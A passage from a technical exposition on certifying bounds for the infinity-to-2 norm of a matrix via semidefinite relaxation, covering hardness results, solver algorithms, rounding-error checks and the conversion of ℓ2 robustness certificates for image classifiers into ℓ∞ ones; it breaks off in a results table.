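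For the SDP, choose vᵢ = aᵢ. The objective becomes the sum of (aᵢ·aⱼ)² over all pairs. The squared inner product of two random unit vectors averages 1/d, since the d squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so the objective is close to N²/d. A dual certificate shows that no other choice does noticeably better. The matrix AAᵀ is close to N/d times the identity, so the squared spectral norm of A is close to N/d. Equal weights of that size are feasible and add up to N²/d. The gap in the square is therefore

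SDP / ‖A‖²∞→2 → 1/(d · m_d²).

In the plane, m₂ is the average of |cos θ|, which is 2/π, so the gap is π²/8 ≈ 1.234. Gasnikov and colleagues work through this case. In three dimensions, one coordinate of a random point on the sphere is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so m₃ = 1/2 and the gap is 4/3. In general, m_d = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d+1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function. As d grows, the distribution of a single coordinate approaches a Gaussian with variance 1/d, whose average absolute value is √(2/(πd)), so the gap tends to π/2.

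| Dimension d | Gap in the square | Gap in the norm | Loss in certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.234 | 1.111 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.333 | 1.155 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.494 | 1.222 | 18% |
| 100 | 1.563 | 1.250 | 20% |
| limit | 1.571 | 1.253 | 20% |

So no better analysis of this relaxation could replace π/2 with a smaller constant. The gap arises because the SDP value is too large. In effect, it uses the mean square of a Gaussian variable, which is 1, while a real perturbation can achieve only the square of the mean absolute value, which is 2/π. The rounding does not cause the gap, because in this example it sets each xᵢ to the sign of g·aᵢ, which gives the best sign vector for the direction g.

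### Could another algorithm do better?

The sphere example concerns one relaxation, and tighter ones exist. Every sign vector satisfies x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ ≥ −1. If we add the corresponding constraint X₁₂ + X₁₃ + X₂₃ ≥ −1 to the SDP, its value on the three plane vectors drops from 4.5 to the correct 4. The SDP can still be solved in polynomial time with such constraints for every triple of inputs and every pattern of sign changes. To show that adding more constraints of this kind cannot bring the worst case below π/2, one has to prove a result about all efficient algorithms.

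The first such proof depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot put forward in 2002. A unique game is a set of variables to be labelled, with constraints that each link two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies nearly all the constraints from games in which every labelling fails nearly all of them. Khot and Assaf Naor derived the π/2 barrier from it. The survey *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011) states that if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below π/2 for maximising a PSD quadratic form over sign vectors.

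Briët, Regev and Saket (2014), in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem*, removed the need for the conjecture. They proved that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to approximate ‖A‖2→1, which is the infinity-to-2 norm of the transpose, to within a factor better than √(2/π) + ε. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an upper bound less than 25% above the norm. This rules out much looser approximations than Hendrickx and Olshevsky's result did.

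Briët and colleagues start from a labelling problem called Smooth Label Cover. Each vertex of a graph receives one of n labels. Each edge has two maps, one for each end, that merge the n labels into fewer groups, and a labelling satisfies the edge if the labels at its two ends fall into the same group. Without assuming any further conjecture, it is known to be NP-hard to tell graphs in which some labelling satisfies every edge from graphs in which no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the edges.

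The reduction then replaces each vertex v's label with a vector a_v in n dimensions, where label i corresponds to the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The edge conditions become linear equations, so the permitted collections of vectors form a subspace. The score of a vertex is the average of |a_v·s| over all sign vectors s with n entries. For a vector that represents a single label, every term is 1, so the score is 1. For a unit vector spread thinly over many coordinates, a_v·s behaves like a standard Gaussian variable, and the score is close to √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. The Berry–Esseen theorem, a quantitative form of the central limit theorem, bounds the error in this approximation.

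Averaging these scores over the vertices gives, up to scaling, the ℓ1 norm of a linear function of the vectors, so the best possible average is a 2-to-1 norm. If some labelling satisfies every edge, this norm is at least 1. If every labelling fails on nearly all edges, the norm is at most slightly above 0.798. For a permitted collection to score clearly higher, a good share of the vertices would need vectors with a few large coordinates, and picking labels from those coordinates would satisfy more edges than any labelling can. An algorithm with a better guarantee than the SDP could therefore distinguish these two cases.

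According to Briët and colleagues, Grothendieck showed in 1953 that the bound on the gap could not be lowered below π/2, and Rietz proved in 1974 that π/2 is enough. Nesterov then turned the inequality into an algorithm.

### Projections and other norms

The problem is no easier in the worst case for orthogonal projections. In the reduction above, the average of (a_v·s)² over all sign vectors s is the squared length of a_v, so the linear map preserves Euclidean length up to scaling. Its outputs form a subspace, and the infinity-to-2 norm of the projection onto that subspace is the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in it, which the reduction shows to be hard. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) also uses a projection in its reduction.

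Bhattiprolu and colleagues place the infinity-to-2 norm in the family of p-to-q norms. When p ≥ q, polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the norm to within a constant factor if q ≤ 2 ≤ p. If 2 lies outside that range, approximation is generally hard to within almost polynomial factors, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The infinity-to-2 norm has q = 2, so it is at the edge of the range where a constant factor is achievable.

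For ℓ∞ perturbations, the achievable approximation factor therefore depends heavily on the output norm. With the ℓ1 norm, the SDP is never off by more than the Grothendieck constant, which is below 1.783. With the ℓ2 norm, the factor is √(π/2). For every finite output exponent above 2, such as the ℓ3 norm, *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan, 2010) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor unless P = NP. With the ℓ∞ norm, the problem is easy again because the answer is the largest ℓ1 norm of any row.

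Inside the constant-factor range, Bhattiprolu and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to get below the factor

1/(γ_p* · γ_q), where γ_r = (E|g|ʳ)^(1/r) for a standard Gaussian variable g and p* = p/(p − 1).

For p = ∞ and q = 2, we have p* = 1, γ₁ = √(2/π) and γ₂ = 1. The hardness factor is therefore √(π/2), and the SDP matches it. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (Ghosh, 2025) gives the same hardness factor.

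Two papers extend what is known about p-to-q norms but don't change the infinity-to-2 case. Anderson, Bakshi and Hopkins (2026), in *Entrywise Low-Rank Approximation and Matrix p→q Norms via Global Correlation Rounding*, give algorithms for p < q whose error is a small fraction of a simple upper bound on the norm, but here p is infinite and q is 2. Truong and Duong (2026), in *On the Induced Norms of Matrices and Grothendieck problems*, derive exact formulas for several special classes, including diagonal, rank-one and orthogonal matrices. The SDP is already exact for the infinity-to-2 norm in these three classes, because diagonal and orthogonal matrices have orthogonal columns, and for a rank-one matrix uvᵀ the signs of v make every term of the objective non-negative. The formulas can therefore save a run of the solver, but they don't tighten the bound.

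### Typical matrices

Hardness proofs use matrices constructed to be difficult, but some large classes of matrices are easy. If every entry of A is non-negative, the best perturbation shifts all inputs in the same direction and the SDP is exact. Trained networks usually have weights of mixed sign, so this case seldom applies directly. Random matrices are a more informative test because they aren't constructed to make the relaxation loose.

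Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, study the maximum of xᵀWx, where W is a large symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/n and x is a sign vector scaled to length 1. The true maximum is about 1.526, a value from the statistical physics of disordered magnets. The spectral bound, given by the largest eigenvalue of W, is about 2. The simple SDP also gives 2, so the separate weights don't improve the bound for these matrices.

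The SDP fails to improve because the eigenvectors of W point in random directions. The projection onto the top 1% of them therefore has nearly equal diagonal entries, so after rescaling it satisfies the SDP's constraints almost exactly. It also uses only eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to the largest eigenvalue of W.

W has negative eigenvalues, so xᵀWx cannot be written as ‖Ax‖², and the ratio 2/1.526 is not a gap for an infinity-to-2 norm. The smallest eigenvalue is about −2, so adding 2 to every diagonal entry makes all the eigenvalues roughly nonnegative. This raises both the true maximum and the bound by 2, to 3.526 and 4. The bound is then too large by a factor of 1.134 for the squared norm and 1.065 for the norm itself, so for a random matrix of this kind the certified radius is about 6% smaller than the exact norm would give.

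Bandeira and colleagues also give conditional evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify any constant below 2 for xᵀWx. They show that no low-degree polynomial in the data can detect a certain hidden structure, and rely on a conjecture that, for problems of this type, other efficient algorithms fail wherever low-degree polynomials do. If the conjecture holds, tighter convex relaxations that run in polynomial time can't certify a constant below 2 either.

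Efficient algorithms can find good sign vectors. Taking the signs of the top eigenvector gives about 1.273, and, assuming a widely believed conjecture from physics, a more elaborate algorithm gets as close to 1.526 as one likes. An attacker could therefore efficiently find a perturbation that is nearly the worst, but a defender who knew its effect still could not efficiently prove that no other perturbation has a much larger effect.

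Proving a bound below 2 would require ruling out a sign vector that lies almost inside the span of the top eigenvectors. That span is a uniformly random subspace, and the evidence suggests that efficient algorithms can't distinguish it from a subspace with such a vector planted in it.

If a subspace nearly contains a sign vector, the projection onto it has an infinity-to-2 norm close to √n, the largest value possible for any projection. A certificate that put the norm of a random projection clearly below √n would therefore show that no sign vector was planted. The same evidence counts against efficient certificates of this kind for any subspace dimension that is a fixed fraction of n.

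When that share is small, every unit vector in a random subspace has roughly Gaussian entries, so the true norm is close to √(2/π) · √n. The SDP bound is close to √n, so the gap is close to the worst case of 1.253. This matches the sphere example, because the columns of a random projection onto few dimensions are spread almost evenly over a sphere.

The projections that Awasthi and colleagues (2019) used on CIFAR-10 images had norms well below even √(2/π) · √n. They are therefore far from random, and the hardness evidence for random subspaces does not apply to them.

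## How is the bound computed for image-sized inputs?

A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels gives a matrix X with 1,024 rows, one for each pixel. A general-purpose solver can solve a problem of that size in about a minute, but the time grows steeply with the number of pixels. Colour triples the number of rows to 3,072. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, X has 150,528 rows and takes up 181 gigabytes in double precision.

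Many general-purpose solvers use an interior-point method, which approaches the optimum from inside the feasible region and solves a large system of linear equations at every step. In *A Curvature-Aware Rank-Adaptive Distributed Augmented-Lagrangian Solver for Large-Scale SDPs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that factorising these systems can take up most of the memory and running time, even when the original data are sparse. In *An Õ(m/ε^3.5)-Cost Algorithm for Semidefinite Programs with Diagonal Constraints*, Lee and Padmanabhan (2019) list running times for the SDP used here. With ordinary matrix multiplication, the fastest interior-point method in their list takes time that grows as n^3.5, where n is the number of rows, so tripling n multiplies that time by about 47.

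Interior-point methods give very accurate answers, but a certificate rarely needs that accuracy. If the bound on the squared norm is 1% above the SDP's optimum, the certified radius shrinks by only 0.5%.

### A bound from one eigenvalue

Awasthi and colleagues (2020) replace the linear systems with a series of eigenvalue computations. Each input i has a positive weight αᵢ, and the weights add up to n. Let D = diag(α), and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2), which is M with each entry Mᵢⱼ divided by √(αᵢαⱼ). Then nλ is an upper bound on the squared norm for any such weights.

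The proof starts with λI − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2), which is PSD because λ is the largest eigenvalue of D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2). Multiplying by D^(1/2) on both sides gives λD − M, which is also PSD. So y = λα is a dual certificate, and its entries add up to nλ.

The weights rescale the inputs as the diagonal factor in a Pietsch factorization does, so solving the dual SDP means finding the weights that give the smallest λ.

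Each trial requires only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which software can approximate by multiplying the matrix by vectors. Since Mv = Aᵀ(Av), it can do this without forming M.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A multiplicative-weights method handles many constraints at once by giving each one a weight and raising the weights of those that the current solution violates. Philip Klein and Hsueh-I Lu applied the idea to the Max-Cut SDP in 1996. The version by Awasthi and colleagues starts with every αᵢ = 1 and repeats four steps, using a small accuracy parameter δ and a damping parameter ρ:

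1. Mix in a small uniform correction, α̃ᵢ = (1 − δ)αᵢ + δ.
2. Compute λ and its unit eigenvector u for the weights α̃. If nλ is the smallest bound so far, store it.
3. Set vᵢ = √n · uᵢ/√α̃ᵢ.
4. Multiply each αᵢ by exp((δ/ρ)(vᵢ² − 1)), then rescale the weights to add up to n.

The vector v maximises vᵀMv under the single constraint Σ α̃ᵢvᵢ² ≤ n, which is easier than the original problem of maximising it with a separate limit vᵢ² ≤ 1 for every pixel. If vᵢ² is above 1, the change to pixel i is too large, so step 4 raises that pixel's weight, and a large change there uses up more of the total in the next round. If vᵢ² is below 1, step 4 lowers the weight.

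The uniform correction keeps every weight α̃ᵢ at δ or above, so vᵢ² is at most n/δ. Without it, a weight could fall almost to zero and make vᵢ² very large.

The algorithm also keeps running averages X of the matrices vvᵀ and y of the certificates λα̃ over the rounds. The average y is itself a certificate, because an average of PSD matrices is PSD. In each round vᵀMv = nλ, so tr(MX) always equals Σ yᵢ. At first, X usually violates some of the constraints Xᵢᵢ ≤ 1. Once no Xᵢᵢ exceeds 1 + δ, dividing X by 1 + δ gives a feasible solution, so the SDP's optimum lies between Σ yᵢ/(1 + δ) and Σ yᵢ, and the algorithm can stop. Stopping sooner gives a looser bound, but still a valid one, because nλ is a valid bound in every round.

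The smallest bound is never larger than the average of the bounds, so it makes sense to keep the certificate from the round that produced it. Awasthi and colleagues do this in the conference version of their paper by storing λα̃. The pseudocode in their preprint instead stores the running average alongside the smallest nλ. That average is a valid certificate, but the bound it certifies may be larger than the one stored with it.

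### Four rounds by hand

If A = diag(2, 1), then M = diag(4, 1) and the squared norm is 5. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the ratio δ/ρ is 0.5.

In the first round both weights are 1, so λ = 4 and the bound is 2 × 4 = 8. The eigenvector is (1, 0), which gives v₁² = 2 and v₂² = 0, so the first input is over its limit and the second is under it. Step 4 multiplies the first weight by e^0.5 and the second by e^−0.5, then rescales them to 1.462 and 0.538. The uniform correction changes them to 1.416 and 0.584 for the second round.

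| Round | Weights α̃ | λ | Bound 2λ | v₁², v₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 4 | 8 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 1.416, 0.584 | 2.825 | 5.65 | 1.41, 0 |
| 3 | 1.623, 0.377 | 2.656 | 5.31 | 0, 5.31 |
| 4 | 0.602, 1.398 | 6.642 | 13.28 | 3.32, 0 |

The best weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the third round slightly overshoots them. The eigenvector then switches to the second input, and v₂² is so large that the next update moves the weights much too far in the other direction. Awasthi and colleagues warn that a very small ρ can cause such oscillations. The stored bound stays at 5.31, from the third round. Its certificate is y = (4.31, 1.00), and diag(y) − M = diag(0.31, 0) is PSD. The resulting bound on the norm is 2.30, compared with a true value of 2.24.

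The average of the three certificates up to that point adds up to 6.32. A much larger ρ would avoid the overshoot but slow the algorithm down. With ρ = n/δ = 20, the scale the convergence proof uses, the weights would take more than 200 rounds to get close to 1.6 and 0.4.

### How many rounds are enough?

Awasthi and colleagues prove that, with ρ proportional to n/δ, O(n log n/δ³) rounds are enough to find a feasible X and a certificate y whose values are within a factor 1 + δ of the SDP's optimum. The proof uses the general fact that, under multiplicative weights, each constraint's violation averaged over T rounds is at most the weighted average violation plus a term of order δ and a term of order ρ log n/(δT). The weighted average violation is of order δ because Σ α̃ᵢvᵢ² = n in every round. The ρ log n/(δT) term falls to δ when T reaches ρ log n/δ², which is proportional to n log n/δ³ for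 this choice of ρ.

If M has m non-zero entries, each round takes time of order m/δ, apart from logarithmic factors, so the total is about nm/δ⁴. The best earlier running-time bound for this SDP, from Sanjeev Arora, Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale, was about n^1.5·m/δ^2.5. Their general method treats the objective as one more constraint, which can be violated by a large amount. Awasthi and colleagues keep the objective separate, which removes a factor of √n, but their bound depends more heavily on δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller than the earlier bound only when n is above 1/δ³. That threshold is 1,000 inputs for δ = 0.1 and a million for δ = 0.01.

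Lee and Padmanabhan's algorithm has a better theoretical running time, of order m/ε^3.5, but its additive error can be as large as ε times the sum of the absolute values of M's entries. For Max-Cut, this sum is at most a small multiple of the optimum, so the error is harmless. For a random projection of 1,024 coordinates onto 200 dimensions, the sum is about ten times the SDP's value. The same relative accuracy then requires an ε ten times smaller, which multiplies the running time by more than 3,000. Awasthi and colleagues reject the algorithm because of its additive error.

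These worst-case round counts are a poor guide to practice. For 1,024 pixels and δ = 0.01, n log n/δ³ is about 7 billion rounds. Awasthi and colleagues use a smaller ρ than the theorem requires and stop when the computed bound no longer improves noticeably. The bound is still valid, but the guarantee on the number of rounds no longer applies.

### Timings from 2020

Awasthi and colleagues compared their algorithm with MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, on a single core of a tablet computer. They filled n-by-n matrices A with independent Gaussian entries and set M = AAᵀ, scaled to have trace 1. They increased n from 500 to 4,500 in steps of 250 and ran five random trials at each size. The average times in seconds include:

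| n | Multiplicative weights | MOSEK |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 66.6 |
| 2,000 | 35.7 | 621 |
| 3,000 | 143 | 1,388 |
| 4,500 | 519 | 5,580 |

The algorithm's SDP values were within 0.5% of MOSEK's, which changes a certified radius by at most about 0.25%. At the larger sizes, the algorithm was 10 to 17 times as fast as MOSEK.

These matrices may be easier than real ones, though. Their eigenvectors point in random directions, so Bandeira and colleagues' argument for random symmetric matrices suggests that equal weights, which the algorithm starts with, are already close to optimal when n is large. A projection or weight matrix that acts much more strongly on some pixels than on others would be a harder test.

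On a machine with a GPU, 200 rounds took 379 seconds for n = 10,000 and about 1,800 seconds for n = 20,000. Awasthi and colleagues report only times for these runs, so it is unclear how tight the bounds were.

### Newer solvers

Interior-point methods are still hard to beat at moderate sizes. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares MOSEK, an interior-point solver, with SDPLR and SCS on Max-Cut SDPs, which have the same diagonal constraints as the SDP for this bound. MOSEK was substantially faster at every size and density tested.

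For much larger problems, most recent solvers use Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro's idea of writing X as UUᵀ, where U has n rows but only k columns, and optimising over U. Row i of U is the unit vector vᵢ from the geometric form of the SDP. There is always an optimal X whose rank k satisfies k(k + 1)/2 ≤ n. For 1,024 pixels, that rank is at most 44, so storing U takes about 45,000 numbers, compared with more than half a million for X.

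One simple method updates a single vector at a time. With the others fixed, the best choice for vᵢ is the sum of Mᵢⱼvⱼ over all j ≠ i, scaled to unit length. According to *Strongly Convex Maximization via the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm with the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz Inequality* (2025), this and related methods perform better in practice on this SDP than Burer and Monteiro's original algorithm.

The problem is no longer convex in U, so a solver might stop at a point that isn't optimal. This is rarely a serious obstacle when k is large enough. If k(k + 1)/2 is greater than the number of constraints, a known theorem guarantees that, for almost every M, any point that passes the usual first- and second-order tests for a local optimum is a global optimum. For 1,024 pixels, k = 45 is enough. Li and colleagues extend the theorem to problems with several PSD matrices.

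Solvers of this kind now handle very large problems. *New Understandings and Computation on Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming* (2025) solves Max-Cut SDPs on graphs with more than a million vertices. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that another solver, cuLoRADS, takes minutes to solve certain SDPs whose matrices have 170 million rows. Li and colleagues divide the work among several GPUs, and their solver runs up to four times as fast on four of them.

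Such graphs are usually sparse, but the weight matrix of a fully connected layer is dense, so each step takes more computation, though it is still practical. For a layer with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs, k = 549 is enough, and computing Aᵀ(AU) takes about 3 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, which a current data-centre GPU can do in less than a second.

A low-rank solver produces a feasible X, which does not by itself certify the bound. We get a certificate by setting yᵢ = (MX)ᵢᵢ and correcting any negative eigenvalue of diag(y) − M with the same shift as before. *cuHALLaR* (Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar shift into its GPU solver, so that the solver's dual solutions always satisfy the constraints in exact arithmetic. Li and colleagues also use the eigenvector for a negative eigenvalue to add a column to U and continue the search.

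### When the computed eigenvalue is too small

The proof that nλ is an upper bound assumes that λ is exactly the largest eigenvalue. For large matrices, software usually approximates λ iteratively. The power method, for example, repeatedly multiplies a trial vector w by the matrix B and returns the ratio wᵀBw/wᵀw. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of this ratio over all vectors, so in exact arithmetic the method approaches it from below. If the method stops too soon, nλ may not be an upper bound.

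In the example above, B = diag(4, 1) in the first round. Suppose the power method starts from w = (0.1, 1) and stops after one multiplication, at (0.4, 1). It returns λ = 1.41, so the supposed bound is 2.83, well below the true squared norm of 5. The margin rule would then give a radius 33% too large. Errors in practice are usually far smaller, but the looseness of the SDP won't always compensate for them, because the SDP is exact for some matrices.

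Brau and colleagues warn about the same problem in certifiers that use the spectral norm. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a related coding error in the power-method routine of an existing certifier. They took an ordinary, non-robust digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely changes the network's true Lipschitz constants. The certifier then computed constants that were far too small, and it certified 98.42% of the test images as both correctly classified and robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

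One remedy is to approximate λ from above. Tobler and colleagues do this for the spectral norm with Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose and then takes the Frobenius norm. For an n × n PSD matrix B, each step squares the matrix. The Frobenius norm of B^N lies between λ^N and √n · λ^N, so its N-th root is at least λ and at most n^(1/(2N)) times λ. Ten squarings give N = 1,024, so for 1,024 pixels the result is at most 0.34% too large. Squaring a large matrix takes much longer than multiplying it by a vector, so it makes sense to do this only for the final weights.

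Rounding errors could still push the result below λ. Tobler and colleagues avoid them by computing with exact fractions, but that took tens of hours for a network trained on CIFAR-10. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) runs the same iteration in double precision with a proven bound on the accumulated rounding error, which took 19.5 seconds for the same network. Both programs bound spectral norms, and λ is the square of the spectral norm of AD^(−1/2), so the same approach works here.

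Another remedy is to search for y in ordinary arithmetic and check only the final certificate. An iterative method approaches the smallest eigenvalue of diag(y) − M from above, so the shift based on its estimate can be too small. In *Maximum Cuts and Fractional Cut Covers*, Benedetto Proença, Carli Silva and colleagues (2026) instead compute this eigenvalue with a standard routine for dense matrices and, if it is negative, shift y by slightly more than necessary. They then compute a Cholesky factorization, which writes diag(y) − M as RᵀR and fails if the matrix is clearly not PSD.

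Rounding leaves a small difference between diag(y) − M and RᵀR. A further shift by the Frobenius norm of this difference compensates for it. In the Max-Cut experiments of Benedetto Proença and colleagues, the largest relative increase in the bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. They point out that the correction falls short of a formal proof because they calculated the difference itself in floating point.

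For a formal proof, the last check has to account for every rounding error. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) called for a rigorous bound on the smallest eigenvalue. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) uses interval arithmetic, in which every operation returns a range certain to contain the true result. *Nonexistence of strongly regular graphs via multipoint spherical semidefinite bounds* (2026) takes a candidate from the solver and then factorises the relevant matrices in exact fractions. The same could be done for a trained network, because its stored weights are exact fractions and AᵀA can therefore be computed without error. One such check covers every image, because the norm depends only on the matrix.

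## How does the norm turn an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ guarantee?

Large networks are much easier to certify against ℓ2 perturbations than against ℓ∞ perturbations. If a classifier begins with a projection Π, dividing its certified ℓ2 radius by ‖Π‖∞→2 gives a certified ℓ∞ radius. One good upper bound on this norm therefore lets us reuse every ℓ2 certificate. On small colour images, this conversion gives radii 1.83 times as large as the standard conversion, but only for perturbations measured in a cosine basis instead of in pixels.

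### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. Given an input x, g returns the class that f predicts most often over noisy copies of x, each made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The method requires no knowledge of f, so it works for networks of any size or design.

Suppose that f returns class A with probability p_A and each other class with probability at most p_B. Then g still answers A after any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

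r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, credit Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter with this formula, the first tight guarantee for Gaussian noise.

A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the probability of A falls most when f returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Only the noise along δ matters in that case, and the probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). By the same argument, the probability of any other class rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖₂ = r.

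For example, let σ = 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1, with p_A = 84.1% and p_B = 15.9%. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5.

In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so *Position* (2025) gives the formula with a lower confidence bound in place of p_A and an upper one in place of p_B. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) uses 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, so no image can have a radius above 3.81σ. Unlike a dual certificate for the norm, this kind of certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which is why *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) calls it probabilistic.

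A larger σ gives larger radii, but f then has to recognise noisier images.

### The √n barrier

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√n, so a guarantee for ℓ2 radius r implies one for ℓ∞ radius r/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so n = 3,072 and √n ≈ 55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 then gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0090, or 2.3 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest pixel values. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, √n ≈ 388 and the same ℓ2 radius gives a third of one step.

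This was still competitive on small images in 2020. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images as correctly classified and robust to changes of two steps. An earlier smoothed classifier reached 60.8%, and no other method in their comparison exceeded 54.0%. But they trained with σ = 0.12, so at 100,000 copies per image and a 0.1% chance of error, the cap of 3.81σ limits every ℓ∞ radius to 2.1 steps.

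Kumar and colleagues show that choosing noise better suited to ℓ∞ perturbations does not solve the problem if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. For example, a base classifier might add up all the pixel values and answer A if the total is below some threshold. If the noise in each of the n pixels has standard deviation σ, the noise in the total has standard deviation σ√n. An attacker who brightens every pixel by ε raises the total by nε, so an ε of order σ/√n is enough to change the answer.

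For Gaussian noise and two classes, this classifier's ℓ∞ radius is exactly r/√n, so the plain conversion cannot be improved without knowing more about f. Other noise of this kind can improve only the constant. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Kumar and colleagues bound the radius by 7.1σ/√n, while Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√n. Uniform noise on a cube does worse, even though the cube has the shape of an ℓ∞ ball. If the noise at each pixel lies between −b and b, the radius is below 2b/n.

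Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, even one in which the noise in different pixels is dependent. If n is a power of two, there are n mutually perpendicular vectors with entries ±1. Multiplying any of them by ε gives a permitted perturbation of length ε√n. To protect every possible base classifier, the noise must make x hard to distinguish from x plus any of these perturbations, so it must spread over a distance of order ε√n in all n directions. Its expected squared length is then of order ε²n², or ε²n per pixel. Because pixel values have a fixed range, this much noise obscures the image when n is large enough.

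Yang and colleagues point out that a need for large noise is only indirect evidence that smoothing must fail. They prove a more direct limit. As long as some classifier can still tell distant inputs apart after the noise is added, any certificate that uses only the class probabilities is limited to an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√n. This holds even if the noise distribution changes from one input to the next.

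### Projecting first

All these results assume that f could be any function. A projection at the start of the network rules out many functions, because the classifier then ignores everything outside a chosen subspace. Blum and colleagues suggested getting around their own result by combining smoothing with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most.

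Let Π be an orthogonal projection and let g be a classifier whose answer depends only on Πx, so that g(x) = h(Πx) for some function h. Suppose g has certified ℓ2 radius r₂(x) at x. Awasthi and colleagues (2020) prove that its ℓ∞ radius satisfies

r∞(x) ≥ r₂(x) / ‖Π‖∞→2.

The proof replaces the attacker's perturbation z with its projection Πz. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so

g(x + Πz) = h(Πx + Π²z) = h(Πx + Πz) = g(x + z).

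The perturbations z and Πz therefore have the same effect on the answer. If no entry of z exceeds ε in absolute value, Πz has Euclidean length at most ε‖Π‖∞→2. If this bound is below r₂(x), the ℓ2 certificate guarantees that Πz does not change the answer, so z does not change it either.

In practice, one divides each image's r₂(x) by the SDP bound on the norm, which is the same for every image.

Smoothing works with this result without modification. One adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, projects the noisy image and passes the projection to the network. The projected noise is still Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction of the subspace, so the vote depends only on Πx.

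For a projection of rank r, the norm lies between √r and √n, so the new radius r₂(x)/‖Π‖∞→2 is never smaller than the plain radius r₂(x)/√n for the same r₂(x). Dividing by anything smaller than the norm would give an invalid radius for some classifiers that depend only on Πx. By duality, the subspace contains a unit vector u whose absolute entries add up to ‖Π‖∞→2. A two-class classifier that compares uᵀx with a threshold depends only on Πx, and an attacker who moves every coordinate by ε can shift uᵀx by ε‖Π‖∞→2. With Gaussian smoothing, this classifier's ℓ∞ radius is exactly r₂(x)/‖Π‖∞→2.

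Projecting can also increase r₂(x). Gaussian noise in n dimensions has a length of about σ√n, which the projection reduces to about σ√r. If the image keeps most of its length, one can raise σ by a factor of up to √(n/r) at the same ratio of noise to signal. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives a related limit for any noise distribution symmetric about the origin. In d dimensions, the ℓ2 radius is less than 5/√d times a typical length of the noise vector, so fewer dimensions permit a larger radius at the same noise length.

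### The CIFAR experiment

Awasthi and colleagues tested the conversion on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. They represented each colour channel by its discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes the 1,024 pixel values as a weighted sum of 1,024 cosine patterns, from a flat one to fine checks. A search for sparse directions then gave a projection of rank 200 for each channel, with a reconstruction error of at most 0.0345. Their multiplicative-weights algorithm certified the following bounds on the norms:

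| Channel | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Lowest possible at this rank | No projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 17.45 | 17.22 | 14.14 | 32 |
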